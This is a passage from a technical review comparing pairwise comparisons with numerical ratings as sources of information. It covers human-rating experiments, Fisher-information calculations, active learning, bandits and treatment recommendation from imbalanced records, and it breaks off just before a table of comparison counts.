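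The paper's premise is that a comparison conveys much less information than a numerical evaluation. The experiment doesn't test this, because the passenger never gave a numerical rating. If 100 scores were as useful as 10 to 15 comparisons, then one comparison was as useful as about 7 to 10 scores, which at face value contradicts the premise. But the scores measured resemblance to drivers in general, while the comparisons reflected this passenger's taste, so the ratio depends on how relevant each source was as well as on the form of its answers. Fewer than 100 scores might also have been enough, which would make the ratio smaller.

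The premise also depends on noise. A comparison carries at most one bit of information. A precise number can carry much more, but a number whose error is as large as the prior uncertainty carries only half a bit.

### Two full sets of answers from real people

*From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) combined ratings and comparisons from real people. Its model treats ratings as a linear function of latent quality with added noise. It also estimates c, the ratio of the noise in ratings to the noise in the impressions behind comparisons. If c is above 1, people confuse items more when rating them than when comparing them.

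They applied the model to four of Shah and colleagues' Mechanical Turk tasks, for which the true values are known. The table gives the root-mean-square error (lower is better) and the total time workers spent.

| Task | Ratings only | Comparisons only | Both | c | Time rating | Time comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between cities | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.91 | 15,176 s | 12,844 s |
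| Age from photographs | 0.442 | none | 0.388 | 0.76 | 6,462 s | 2,790 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 | 1.74 | 7,431 s | 5,218 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.81 | 9,706 s | 17,505 s |

The combined estimates used every answer of both kinds, so collecting the data took the sum of the two times. Mixing still increased the error on two tasks. For piano notes, comparisons alone did slightly better in less than half the time. For spelling, ratings alone did better in about a third of the time. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues observe that mixing can increase the error when one format is much less accurate than the other. Extra data should not hurt on average if the model weights each answer correctly, so either the model's noise estimates were wrong or the increase was partly due to chance. Chance is plausible because the tasks had only ten notes and eight paragraphs.

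On distances, adding comparisons to the ratings cut the error by 27% but increased the total time by 85%. Independent errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so spending the extra time on more ratings should have brought the error down to about 0.19, almost the same as mixing achieved. For ages, the same calculation gives 0.37, slightly better than the mixture's 0.388. These estimates overstate the benefit of more ratings, because more ratings would not remove a bias that workers share. Still, the extra time could explain both results without any special benefit from combining formats.

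In the age task, ratings did help in a different way, by connecting separate groups of photographs. No photograph was compared with one from another group, so the comparisons alone could not put all the photographs on one scale.

Results for image and video quality depended on the dataset. For 60 compressed videos, c was 1.5, and adding ratings to the comparisons hardly changed the scale. The scales with and without ratings had a correlation of 0.997. In TID2013, a large image dataset, c was 1.24 and ratings again made little difference, though it had far more comparisons than ratings. In LIVE, another image dataset, c was 0.8, so ratings were less noisy than comparisons. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend a pilot study to estimate c before choosing a format.

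In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 art experts judged the same paintings in both formats, but again gave unequal numbers of judgments, with 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons, or about 12 comparisons per rating. The experts agreed with each other more on comparisons (average Kendall's W of 0.795) than on ratings (0.697), and they still did in a check with equal numbers of judgments.

The paper then used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on most as fixed anchors on the 1–5 scale, while the comparisons determined the order. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.282 points without these anchors and 0.157 with them. This is some evidence that ratings help to set the scale, but both methods were pulled towards the same anchors, so they would have moved closer together even if the anchors had been wrong.

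### Dividing a fixed budget

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues simulated observers judging 30 images of known quality, and held effort equal across formats, measured by how long real people had taken. In the mixed version, half the observers rated images and half compared them. Across four values of c from 0.5 to 2, the less noisy format did better, and the mixture fell between the two, as the arithmetic of precision predicts. They recommend mixing mainly when nobody knows which format is noisier.

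Another simulation, with c at 1.24, tested incomplete data. After about 4,600 seconds of effort, the error was 0.277 for ratings alone and 0.200 for comparisons alone. A mixture had an error of 0.207, although a fifth of its ratings were missing and its comparisons fell into two unconnected groups. The mixture was no more accurate than comparisons alone, but mixing made the unconnected comparisons usable.

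Fageot and colleagues looked for conditions in which a mixture wins outright. Their model, SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), gives item a a latent score θₐ and treats a rating as a comparison with a threshold θ₀:

p(comparison r of b with c) ∝ f(r) · exp(r(θ_b − θ_c)),

p(rating t of a) ∝ g(t) · exp(t(θₐ − θ₀)).

Here f and g describe the spread of answers when there is no difference to report. If r can only be −1 or 1, the first line is a Bradley-Terry model. If r can take any value between −1 and 1, the answers are graded. The learner estimates θ₀ along with the scores, using Gaussian priors for both. All ratings share one threshold, so the simulated raters don't differ in how generous or harsh they are, which removes one of the main arguments for comparisons.

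All the experiments used synthetic data on 100 items. In the first, scores followed a normal distribution, and a comparison used as much of the budget as a rating. The learner chose items and pairs at random, and success was measured by ordinary correlation with the true scores. Ratings, comparisons and an even mixture gave almost the same results at every budget from 10 to 100,000, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

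Fageot and colleagues then changed four things:

- Scores came from a Cauchy distribution, which produces a few extreme values.
- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
- The measure of success gave each item a weight of exp(true score), so the top items counted most.
- The learner spent the first part of its budget on ratings, then mostly compared items that the ratings had put near the top.

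In these experiments, mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone at every budget tested. The gain was largest with a budget of 100,000, yes-or-no ratings, items in five known groups, and comparisons that each used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. In that setting, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. It stayed near 0.9 whether comparisons took up 10% or 90% of the budget.

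Ratings alone fail in this setting because they all use the same threshold. Under a logistic curve, an item 5 units above the threshold gets a thumbs-up 99.3% of the time, and one 8 units above gets it 99.97% of the time. Ratings can hardly separate the two, while a direct comparison puts them in the right order 95% of the time. Comparisons alone fail partly because each uses so much of the budget that only 12,500 are possible, or about 2.5 for each possible pair. The comparison-only learner also had no first phase to guide it, so it spread its comparisons over all the pairs at random.

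The comparisons-only learner was therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to the form of its answers. A further experiment corrected this by letting a learner use comparisons in the first phase too. When the budget was 10,000, ratings had five levels, and each comparison used three times as much of the budget as a rating, starting with ratings still gave the best result, at a roughly even split between ratings and comparisons. This is better evidence for mixing than the rise from 0.6 to 0.9, though the benefit was less stable across splits.

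The weighted measure also usually depends on just one or two items. In a typical draw of 100 Cauchy scores, the highest is about 46 and the second highest about 19, so the top item has hundreds of billions of times the weight of the next. The published formula would give a result close to 1 whenever the top item's estimated score was positive. This is hard to reconcile with a value of 0.6, so the actual calculation may have been different. Either way, the figures do not show a general improvement in the scores of 100 items.

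Goldberger and Rudi also simulated a fixed budget, but their comparisons-only learner chose its pairs as carefully as the mixed learner did. The task was to pick the best few of 10 to 160 items on a small budget, equal to four ratings per item. Ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. Loss was how far the chosen items fell short of the true best.

Using only ratings multiplied the loss by 1.34 to 15.9. When a comparison counted as two ratings against the query budget, using only comparisons was about as good as mixing. When it counted as three, the loss rose by 57–167% for comparisons alone but by only 43–88% for the mixed learner, which could switch to ratings. So once both learners choose their questions well, the value of mixing depends heavily on how much of the budget a comparison uses.

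The mixed learner spent the first half of its budget mostly on ratings, then gradually turned to comparisons between items near the cut-off. A fixed rule that used ratings for the first half and comparisons for the second did worse in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, and slightly better in the other two. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) follows a similar order with real viewers, who rate every image first and then compare only the pairs that the ratings left unclear.

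Getting the timing right requires knowing how reliable the answers are. Goldberger and Rudi tested a learner with raters who were more accurate than it assumed, at 85% for ratings and 90% for comparisons. Its loss was 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160 than that of a learner with the correct accuracies. Several thumbs-up in a row made it overconfident about the first good items it found, so it began comparing them before it had rated the others enough. Differences between raters' thresholds had little effect.

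Both sets of simulations assume how much effort a comparison takes relative to a rating, and the image-quality data do not support those assumptions. For TID2013, people took 7.7 seconds to rate an image and 3.4 seconds to compare a pair. For the compressed videos, after a fixed ten seconds of viewing, a rating took 6.1 seconds and a comparison took 1.2. When comparisons are this much faster, Goldberger and Rudi's results suggest that ratings would add little to the choice of the best few. A comparison might well take as much effort as three ratings if it meant reading two long essays instead of one. But as Fageot and colleagues point out, most of that effort is in the reading, and someone who has already read both essays can compare them with little extra effort.

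## How much one answer is worth in theory

Each comparison requires examining two options, so a learner may learn more from a comparison than from a direct answer, but less per option examined. We can calculate both amounts using Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information an answer gives about an unknown quantity.

### One comparison against two ratings

Let δ = f(a) − f(b) be the gap between options a and b, and let s be the standard deviation of the error in a judged difference, so that the source prefers a with probability Φ(δ/s). The Fisher information in an answer is the average squared slope of its log-likelihood (the logarithm of the answer's probability) as a function of δ. If one answer carries information I, no unbiased estimate of δ from n independent answers can have a variance below 1/(nI). With many answers, the usual methods come close to that limit.

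Write z = δ/s. The slope is φ(z)/(sΦ(z)) when the source picks a and −φ(z)/(s(1 − Φ(z))) when it picks b. Squaring each slope and weighting it by the probability of its answer gives

I(δ) = φ(z)² / (s² Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))).

| Gap between the options | How often the better one wins | Information in one comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64/s² | 160 |
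| s | 84% | 0.44/s² | 230 |
| 2s | 98% | 0.13/s² | 760 |
| 3s | 99.9% | 0.015/s² | 6,900 |

Comparisons of distant options give little information about the size of the gap because the answers are so predictable. The information from ratings does not depend on the gap. If each rating has error variance v and the rater has no offset, the difference between two ratings has variance 2v, so the two ratings together give information 1/(2v) about the gap, or 1/(4v) each. For two close options, a comparison therefore gives more information per question than a rating when s is below about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the rating error. When the options lie 2s apart, s has to be below about 0.72 times that standard deviation.

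Suppose, as in the data-processing objection, that a person compares two options by rating each one privately and naming the higher. The error in the judged difference then has variance s² = 2v. For close options, the comparison carries 0.32/v of information, which is 64% of what the two private ratings held and more than the 0.25/v in a single rating. But the person has to examine two options to make the comparison, so it provides only 0.16/v per option examined, less than a rating does. If examining the options takes most of the effort, the learner should ask this person for both ratings. A comparison provides more information per option examined only if s is below about 1.13 times the rating's standard deviation, which requires people to judge differences more accurately than their ratings imply.

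These figures concern the size of the gap, and much less is lost when the goal is only to learn the order. For options 2s apart, one comparison by this person identifies the better option 98% of the time. The two private ratings would do so exactly as often, although the comparison carries only 13% as much information about the gap. Ratings do better when the learner can average several of them. For options half of s apart, being right 95% of the time takes a majority vote over 17 comparisons or an average over 22 ratings. The person examines an option 34 times with comparisons and 22 times with ratings.

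### Many options

With two options, half the information in the ratings concerns their overall level, which does not help to estimate the gap between the options. With a hundred options that share falls to a hundredth, so the two-option calculation makes comparisons look better relative to ratings than they would with more options.

Shah and colleagues analysed the general case in the paper that introduced their Mechanical Turk experiments. Their Theorem 1 concerns d items and n answers, where n is large. People either rate each item n/d times or compare every pair equally often. The theorem gives the minimax error, which is the smallest error that any method can guarantee when the true values are as unfavourable as possible. The average squared error per item is

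ratings: σ_c² d/n,

comparisons: between 0.0008κ σ_o² d/n and (5/κ²) σ_o² d/n.

Here σ_c is the standard deviation of the error in a rating, and σ_o, called s above, is the standard deviation of the error in a judged difference. The true values lie between −B and B, and κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)).

Both errors are proportional to d/n, so neither format pulls ahead as items are added, just as neither does as answers accumulate.

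The constants are too loose to show which format is better, however. Even in the most favourable case, where B is tiny compared with the noise, κ is 0.25 and the constants are 0.0002 and 80. The theorem then guarantees that comparisons win only if σ_o is below 0.11σ_c, and that ratings win only if σ_o is above 71σ_c. The rough ratios from the Mechanical Turk data, 0.87 for circles and 1.2 for ages, fall well inside the undecided range. When B equals σ_o, the upper constant exceeds 10,000. It grows because some pairs may then be so far apart that people almost never disagree about them, which makes the size of the gap hard to estimate. In their 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary for future work. (That paper also prints the total error over all items as proportional to d/n in both formats. It should be d²/n, but the slip does not affect the comparison.)

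For items of nearly equal value, the missing constant comes from adding up the Fisher information from all the pairs, which gives an error per item of about 0.79σ_o² d/n when d is large. Comparisons are then more informative per question than direct answers if σ_o is below about 1.13σ_c, instead of 1.6σ_c as with two options. For someone who compares options by privately rating both, σ_o/σ_c is 1.41, so comparisons are more informative per question than ratings when there are two options, but less informative when there are three or more. By the same calculation, comparisons are clearly better for the circles and nearly tied with direct answers for the ages.

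### Which pairs to compare

The choice of pairs to compare can matter more than the choice of format. Shah and colleagues treat the items as points and draw a line between any two that people compare. If the lines do not connect all the items, no amount of data can put them on one scale, and if the connections are weak, the error is large.

The table below shows how the total error grows for four designs. The last column uses the 2015 paper's formula for numerical differences, with 100 items. The ratios also hold for plain comparisons when the items are close in value.

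| Design | Growth of total error | Error with 100 items, relative to comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | d²/n | 1 |
| Every item against one reference item | d²/n | 2 |
| Two groups, with all pairs inside each and one pair joining them | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 14 |
| A chain, each item against the next | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 34 |

In a chain, the estimated gap between the first and last items contains the errors of all 99 links. In the two-group design, only one of the 2,451 comparisons connects the groups. On Mechanical Turk, Shah and colleagues assigned 140 workers per task to five designs, and comparing all pairs generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest.

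Comparing all pairs is rarely practical, but a sparse design can have the same growth rate if the compared pairs are well spread. Comparing each of 100 items with six others takes 300 pairs instead of 4,950. Asking people to pick the best of several items also leaves the growth rate unchanged and alters only the constant, as long as the number of items per question has a fixed limit.

### Searching for the best option

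A learner searching for the best hearing-aid setting doesn't need accurate values for all the bad ones. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for such searches, which usually model the unknown function with a Gaussian process. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) proved in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* that, for common kernels, a learner can find a near-best option from comparisons with the same order of number of questions as from numerical values.

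The remaining error, ε, is the amount by which the best option's chance of beating the chosen one exceeds 50%. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε² for the squared-exponential kernel. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, it grows as 1/ε^(2 + D/ν), where D is the number of inputs and ν measures smoothness. With two inputs and ν = 2.5, halving the error takes about seven times as many questions, with either comparisons or direct answers.

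Their learner works in rounds. Within each round, it always queries the pair whose difference is most uncertain. At the end of the round, it drops every option that is, with high confidence, worse than another. The remaining options are increasingly similar, so later queries concern the close pairs on which comparisons are most informative.

Under the logistic model, a comparison carries information p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer. This is 0.25 for options of equal value, but about 0.000045 for options ten units apart. If values range from −5 to 5, the inverse of the smallest possible information is just over 22,000. An earlier bound by Pásztor and colleagues contained the square of this number, about 485 million. Kayal and colleagues removed it from the main term, though it still affects the first round, before the learner has dropped any options. Their guarantee holds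 only above some minimum number of questions.

"The same order" also doesn't account for how noisy the numerical answers are. Suppose an instrument reports f with a standard deviation of 0.1. One reading of each of two options gives information of 50 about the gap between them, while a logistic comparison of close options gives 0.25. Each reading is then worth 100 comparisons, even though the two formats can have the same growth rate.

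Kayal and colleagues acknowledge that the claim that the bound cannot be improved is informal. The matching lower limit comes from work on numerical answers with Gaussian noise, whereas the logistic model corresponds to Gumbel noise. Their experiments tested the new method against another that learns from comparisons, using artificial functions and Yelp restaurant ratings. No learner received numerical values, so the experiments do not test whether comparisons and numerical answers perform similarly in practice.

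### Error-free comparisons and exponential savings

Comparisons can reduce the number of questions by far more than a constant factor when they are error-free and the direct answers are only yes or no. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that must label every item in a pool, such as films that a person likes or dislikes. An item x has a positive label when f(x) ≥ 0, where f is linear. The learner can ask for the label of any item or ask which of two items has the higher f.

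Suppose each film has two features, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane, and a straight line separates the liked films from the disliked ones. If the points lie on a circle, a line can cut off any single point. When only one film is disliked, a learner that only asks for labels may therefore have to check every film to find it.

With comparisons, the learner can proceed as follows:

1. Pick 30 unlabelled points at random and ask for their labels.
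2. Use comparisons to find the positive point q that is closest to the boundary, and likewise the closest negative point.
3. Draw rays from q through its two neighbours, p and r, on the outline of the positive points. Label everything between the rays positive, and do the same on the negative side.
4. Repeat with the points that remain.

The third step is safe because f is linear. Any point between the rays can be written as x = q + α(p − q) + β(r − q), with α and β at least zero, so f(x) = f(q) + α(f(p) − f(q)) + β(f(r) − f(q)). Both differences are at least zero because q has the lowest value of the three. Therefore f(x) is at least f(q), and x is positive too.

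Each pass takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of labelling half of the remaining points. Labelling a million points therefore takes at most about 2,400 questions on average, compared with up to a million labels. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

With three or more features, the number of questions does not always grow logarithmically. Kane and colleagues construct sets of n points for which it must grow in proportion to n, because many boundaries put the points in the same order and so cannot be distinguished by comparisons. Growth is again logarithmic if the features have a limited number of digits, or if no point lies too close to the boundary relative to the spread of the points. If there are D features and every point is at most ρ from the origin and at least γ from the boundary, the number of questions is about D log(ρ/γ)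 log n, apart from smaller logarithmic factors.

These results rely on a quantity called the inference dimension, which is the smallest k such that any k points include one whose label follows from the answers about the others. If k is finite, about k log k log n questions are enough. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, a 2020 follow-up, uses an average-case version to show that few questions can be enough even when k is infinite, provided that large random samples are rarely difficult.

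These savings are consistent with the constant-factor results because they are measured against yes-or-no labels, which are very coarse, and because they assume perfect comparisons. A learner that could read f exactly would need only three readings to determine a linear function on the plane. Kane and colleagues assume that people can always tell f = 1.001 from f = 1.0001, and they leave noisy comparisons to future work. Under Thurstone's model, the answer for such a pair is almost random, and choosing the wrong q could lead the learner to mislabel many points at once. Noise also prevents the learner from estimating a gap's size exponentially fast. Each comparison carries at most 0.64/s² of information about the gap, so the variance of an estimate from n comparisons cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/n. This limit disappears only as s approaches zero.

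### Comparisons that reduce the number of labels

A learner that needs numerical predictions can use comparisons to reduce the number of numerical answers, or labels, it needs. In *Regression with Comparisons*, Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) calculated how large this reduction can be for a function of D inputs with a bounded rate of change. With m noisy labels and no comparisons, the squared error falls as m^(−2/(D + 2)). With eight inputs, halving the error takes 32 times as many labels.

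If the learner also has a perfect ranking of n items, the error is of order

m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/D),

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of inputs no longer affects the first term, and halving that term takes only 2.8 times as many labels. The difficulty has moved to the second term, which with eight inputs takes 16 times as many ranked items to halve. The exchange pays off when ranking is cheap.

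To achieve this rate, the learner first uses isotonic regression, which adjusts the labels as little as possible so that they never decrease from the bottom of the ranking to the top. It then gives each unlabelled item the adjusted value of the nearest labelled item below it in the ranking. For a new item, it uses the value of the most similar ranked item.

Errors in the ranking add to the squared error. If ν is the number of misordered pairs divided by n², they add at most order √ν for this method, and at least order ν² for any method in the worst case. For ν = 0.01 these are 0.1 and 0.0001, so the bounds leave the size of the effect largely undetermined. When the learner has to build the ranking from noisy comparisons, Xu and colleagues assume that the probability of a right answer is always above 50% by at least some fixed margin. Under Thurstone's model, this assumption fails for near-ties.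 That should do less harm here than in Kane and colleagues' method, because swapping two items with almost equal values hardly changes the predictions.

For a linear function f(x) = w · x, doubling w changes no comparison, so comparisons can reveal the direction of w but not its length. The learner therefore estimates the direction from comparisons and the length from labels. With m labels, D inputs and n now the number of comparisons, the squared error is of order 1/m + exp(−n/D) if the comparisons are error-free and well chosen. Labels alone give D/m. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 with 50 inputs takes 5,000 labels alone, or 100 labels and about 230 comparisons. More comparisons do not reduce the 1/m term, and mistakes in the comparisons limit how small the squared error can get.

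In simulations with 50 inputs and noisy answers, adding well-chosen comparisons to labels improved on labels alone when a label cost more than about three times as much as a comparison. For randomly chosen comparisons, the ratio had to be above about five. Xu and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to compare and estimate the prices of Airbnb listings. Comparisons took 64 seconds and price estimates took 63, but the comparisons had fewer errors. For the same total working time, the ranking method predicted prices better than nearest-neighbour methods that used only labels. The improvement was smaller when the methods predicted the price workers would guess instead of the real price.

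### Learners that can get both kinds of answer

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns from the results. Regret is the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best arm. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that, in every round, picks one arm and sees its outcome, and also picks a pair of arms and sees which wins. A weight α sets how much regret from the single picks counts relative to regret from the pairs.

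To rule out an inferior option over T rounds, the learner needs about log T units of information about it from outcomes and comparisons combined. Regret and information both grow in proportion to the number of answers, so the plan with the least regret uses only one format for each inferior option, the one that gives more information per unit of regret. The better format may differ from option to option, so using both can still help overall.

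The two treatments, with risks of 50% and 30%, show how this depends on the kind of comparison. If both kinds of regret have equal weight, the regret from ruling out the riskier treatment is at least about 1.15 log T when the learner uses single patients' outcomes. This lower bound is about 1.24 log T when each comparison is between two patients' outcomes, with ties settled by a coin toss. It drops to 0.19 log T when the source compares the two risks themselves and is right 99% of the time.

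Wang and colleagues' better algorithm, DecoFusion, matches their lower bound up to a constant when the best option is also the most useful one to compare the others with. If either kind of answer adds no regret, DecoFusion's total regret stops growing with T, because the learner can explore using only that kind. In one simulation, its regret was about 41 times lower than that of a simpler method that also used both kinds. Wang and colleagues assume only that outcomes and comparisons agree on the order of the options. Unlike in the joint Gaussian-process model, a comparison therefore cannot improve the estimate of an option's average outcome.

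*Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restored that link. In its model, both kinds of answer depend on the same weights on the options' features, and the learner must identify the best option with a chosen confidence in as few questions as possible. A direct answer gives information along the option's own features, and a comparison gives information along the difference between two options' features. The learner adds both kinds of information in a single matrix and divides its questions between options and pairs to reduce the uncertainty in the least certain gap between the leading option and its rivals. If the formats differ in cost, it does the same calculation per unit of cost.

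In simulations with 3 to 13 options, this learner needed fewer questions than versions restricted to one format. With three options and cost ratios from 1:3 to 3:1, the cost-aware version shifted towards the lower-cost format and had a lower total cost whenever the formats' costs differed. Comparisons were important in this set-up because the best option drew a positive direct answer about 97% of the time, so one more "yes" revealed little. All the data were simulated from the assumed logistic model. Zeng and colleagues warn that their guarantees may fail if ratings and comparisons reflect different preferences.

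Other recent work uses comparisons only occasionally, to supplement ordinary outcomes. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the learner can request a comparison at a penalty and does so only when its two leading options look close, but the evidence is preliminary. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026) analyses the value of asking directly for the best action a limited number of times. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) combines one kind of answer about items with another about key terms, and proves a tighter bound on regret than outcomes alone give. Its extra questions carry no penalty and follow a fixed schedule. Letting the learner choose the format and decide when a question is worth its penalty remains an open problem in that setting.

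## Choosing between two treatments with comparative feedback

Unlike a bandit learner, which can try any option and observe the result, a doctor with only old patient records has to learn from treatments that other doctors chose, and they did not choose at random. Sundin and colleagues studied how a learner limited to such records should choose a few extra questions before it recommends a treatment. Its recommendations were better in an experiment where each question returned a comparison of two risks than in one where each question returned the outcome in a single simulated patient. This advantage may not hold for comparisons in general, because the simulated source of the comparisons also had far more information than a single patient's outcome could provide.

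### Records that leave out one treatment

Suppose that among patients over 70, treatment A harms 80% and treatment B harms 60%. Doctors have noticed this, so every patient over 70 in the records took B. A Gaussian-process model fitted to these records estimates B's risk at about 60%. Because doctors avoided A, the model has no data on it at this age, and its estimate for A is the prior mean, a risk of 50%. The model therefore recommends A, the more dangerous treatment.

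Statisticians call this problem imbalance, meaning that patients on one treatment differ in age or other characteristics from patients on the other. Sundin and colleagues assume that the doctors' choices depended only on recorded characteristics. If doctors also avoided giving A to frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, a model could lead to the wrong choice of treatment even with plenty of data at every age.

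They also prove that imbalance raises the minimum chance of a wrong recommendation. For patients of a given type, their lower bound on that chance is

2K²D²C^(n₁ + n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of similar patients on each treatment, average outcomes lie between −K and K, and D and C are lower limits on the prior density and on the likelihood of any outcome. The bound shrinks exponentially as similar patients accumulate. However, it depends only on their total number, so it is the same for 30 patients on B and none on A as for 15 on each. Imbalance raises the bound only because the proof assumes that one group loses patients without the other gaining any. The theorem is really about scarce data, and the example of the over-70s shows the harm from imbalance more directly.

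### The estimated Type S error

A Type S error is a mistake about the sign of a difference, such as naming the riskier treatment as the safer one. The learner cannot observe its own error rate, but it can estimate it from the model. If the predicted difference between the two treatments' outcomes for a target patient is normal with mean m and variance v, the estimated Type S error is

γ̂ = Φ(−|m| / √v).

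The value of γ̂ is high when the predicted difference is small or the uncertainty is large. In the example, suppose the predicted log-odds of harm are 0.41 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0 for A, with a standard deviation of 1. For the difference in log-odds, m is 0.41 and v is 1.04, so γ̂ is 35%. A is still the recommended treatment, but the recommendation is little better than a guess.

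To test the warning, Sundin and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of records with varying imbalance and fitted a separate Gaussian process to each treatment. The correlation between the estimated and actual error rates was about 0.7.

The formula has a weakness because v includes the chance variation in individual patients' outcomes as well as the model's uncertainty about the averages. Suppose a doctor knows for certain that the risks are 50% on A and 30% on B. B is certainly the right choice, but in 15% of pairs the patient on B will still fare worse than the patient on A. An error rate calculated from predicted outcomes would therefore stay at 15% however much the doctor learned.

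To choose a question, the learner updates the model as if it had received each possible answer in turn, and recalculates γ̂ for the target patient each time. It then averages the results, weighting each answer by its predicted probability, and asks the question with the lowest average. In the example, a reading of A's log-odds with an error variance of 1 would lower the expected γ̂ from 35% to 23%. The same reading of B would leave it at 35%, because the model's estimate of B's risk is already precise and no plausible answer would change the recommendation.

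This holds generally, because a well-calibrated probability does not change on average when new data arrive. The expected error therefore falls only if at least one answer would reverse the recommendation. This means the rule assigns no value to a question that could reverse the recommendation only together with a second question. Sundin and colleagues therefore added a version that maximises the expected information about whether the recommendation is wrong, so that smaller changes in confidence also count. This version did slightly better than the original rule in all their experiments.

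### Asking about treatments that patients did not receive

It would help to know what happens when an older patient takes A, but giving someone a treatment only to learn about another patient is generally unethical. Sundin and colleagues propose asking an expert about past patients instead. According to the records, a 75-year-old took B and was unharmed, so the learner asks the expert what would have happened if that patient had taken A. They call this counterfactual elicitation because it concerns an outcome that never occurred.

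The expert can be asked either to estimate the missing outcome or to say which of the two treatments would have been better for that patient. A workshop version of the paper, *Active Learning for Improving Decision-Making from Imbalanced Data* (2019), motivates the second option by suggesting that comparisons may be more natural for experts to give. In both cases, the model treats the expert's answers as a separate source from the records, and for numerical estimates it learns a separate noise level.

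### The simulated patients

The main simulation has one patient characteristic, x, spread evenly between −4.5 and 4.5. The outcome is whether an adverse effect occurs. The log-odds of harm are a weighted sum of three bell-shaped curves, centred at −3, 0 and 3, with different weights for the two treatments. The printed weights give the following risks at the three centres. The last column shows how many patients a doctor would need to observe on each treatment to identify the riskier one 95% of the time by counting adverse effects.

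| Patient | Risk on treatment 0 | Risk on treatment 1 | Patients needed per treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −3 | 63% | 82% | 28 |
| x = 0 | 82% | 62% | 26 |
| x = 3 | 82% | 18% | 3 |

Each set of records contained 30 patients, about ten in each third of the range. According to the main text, patients were more likely to have received the better treatment. The supplement's rule assigns treatments based only on whether x is below −1.5. As printed, it gives every patient the riskier treatment, so the two labels are probably swapped. With the labels corrected, the records contain no patient who took the riskier treatment. In the left and middle regions, that treatment can look safer than it is, as A did for the over-70s. On the right, treatment 1 has such a low risk that the model should prefer it from the start.

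Sundin and colleagues spaced nine target patients evenly along the range, three in each region, and repeated the experiment 100 times with new records. The learner fitted a logistic regression that already had the right centres and widths for the curves, so it had to learn only six weights. A direct query returned one yes-or-no outcome for a past patient on the treatment that patient had not received.

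The rule based on Type S error raised the share of correct recommendations faster than uncertainty sampling, which asks about the outcome that is hardest for the model to predict. The difference was statistically significant in two of the three regions. Uncertainty sampling concentrated its questions on patients whose estimated risk was close to 50%, even if they were nothing like the target.

Two other rules did better than uncertainty sampling. One, called targeted information gain, chooses the question expected to give the most information about the target patient's own outcomes. It did about as well as the Type S rule, and in two regions both produced a significant improvement after a single question. One question could be enough because the model began with so little information about the missing treatment that one adverse outcome could change its recommendation. The other rule chooses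 the question expected to give the most information about the model as a whole. After five questions, it did nearly as well as targeted information gain and the Type S rule. It also reduced imbalance the most, while the Type S rule barely reduced it, so a learner can recommend the right treatment for one patient without correcting the imbalance in the records as a whole.

The results were similar on data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a real trial with 747 infants and 25 recorded characteristics. Researchers had removed some of the treated infants to create imbalance and generated the outcomes artificially, so the outcomes under both treatments were known for every infant. For each infant in turn, the learner received 100 randomly chosen records and could query a noisy simulated source for further outcomes. The model used a Gaussian process for each treatment, and one question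 was again enough for a significant improvement.

### Why comparisons did better

In the last experiment, the learner's queries were about which treatment had the lower risk for a past patient. The simulated patients were the same, but the model was a Gaussian process that could learn from outcomes and comparisons together through a joint likelihood. Over the same nine targets and 100 repetitions, recommendations improved quickly, and Sundin and colleagues report better results than with direct queries. They explain that a comparison was more informative than a single outcome because it gave information about which risk was higher.

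That explanation is correct, but the advantage came mainly from how much the source knew, as it did with the doctor's four kinds of answer. If a doctor knows that one treatment has a risk of 50% and the other 30%, but not which is which, an error-free comparison provides one bit of information, while one patient's outcome provides about 0.03 bits.

Isolating the effect of the question's form would require a third kind of question, in which the same source estimates one of the two risks. None of the runs included one. The general proposal allows numerical estimates, but in the binary simulation a direct query always returned a single outcome.

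The models also differed. The published code, *active learning for decision making*, has separate files for the logistic regression and the Gaussian process with comparisons. The logistic regression had the true form of the risk curves built in, so the difference probably favoured the direct queries, which makes the comparisons' advantage more impressive. But the two models may have made different recommendations before the first question, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers.

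The paper also does not give the likelihood for comparisons or the simulated source's error rate. The formal definition allows no errors, although the paper also describes comparisons as possibly mistaken. The result would be much more relevant to human experts if the error rate were 20% than if it were zero. Sundin and colleagues left the study of human experts to future work.

### How many outcomes one comparison replaces

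A real expert makes mistakes, so the value of a comparison depends on how often the expert is right. Treatments A and B have risks of 50% and 30%. A doctor who counts outcomes needs about 31 patients on each treatment, 62 in all, to identify the safer one 95% of the time. The next table shows how many comparisons are needed to reach the same accuracy by majority vote, if each has the same probability of being right and their errors are independent.

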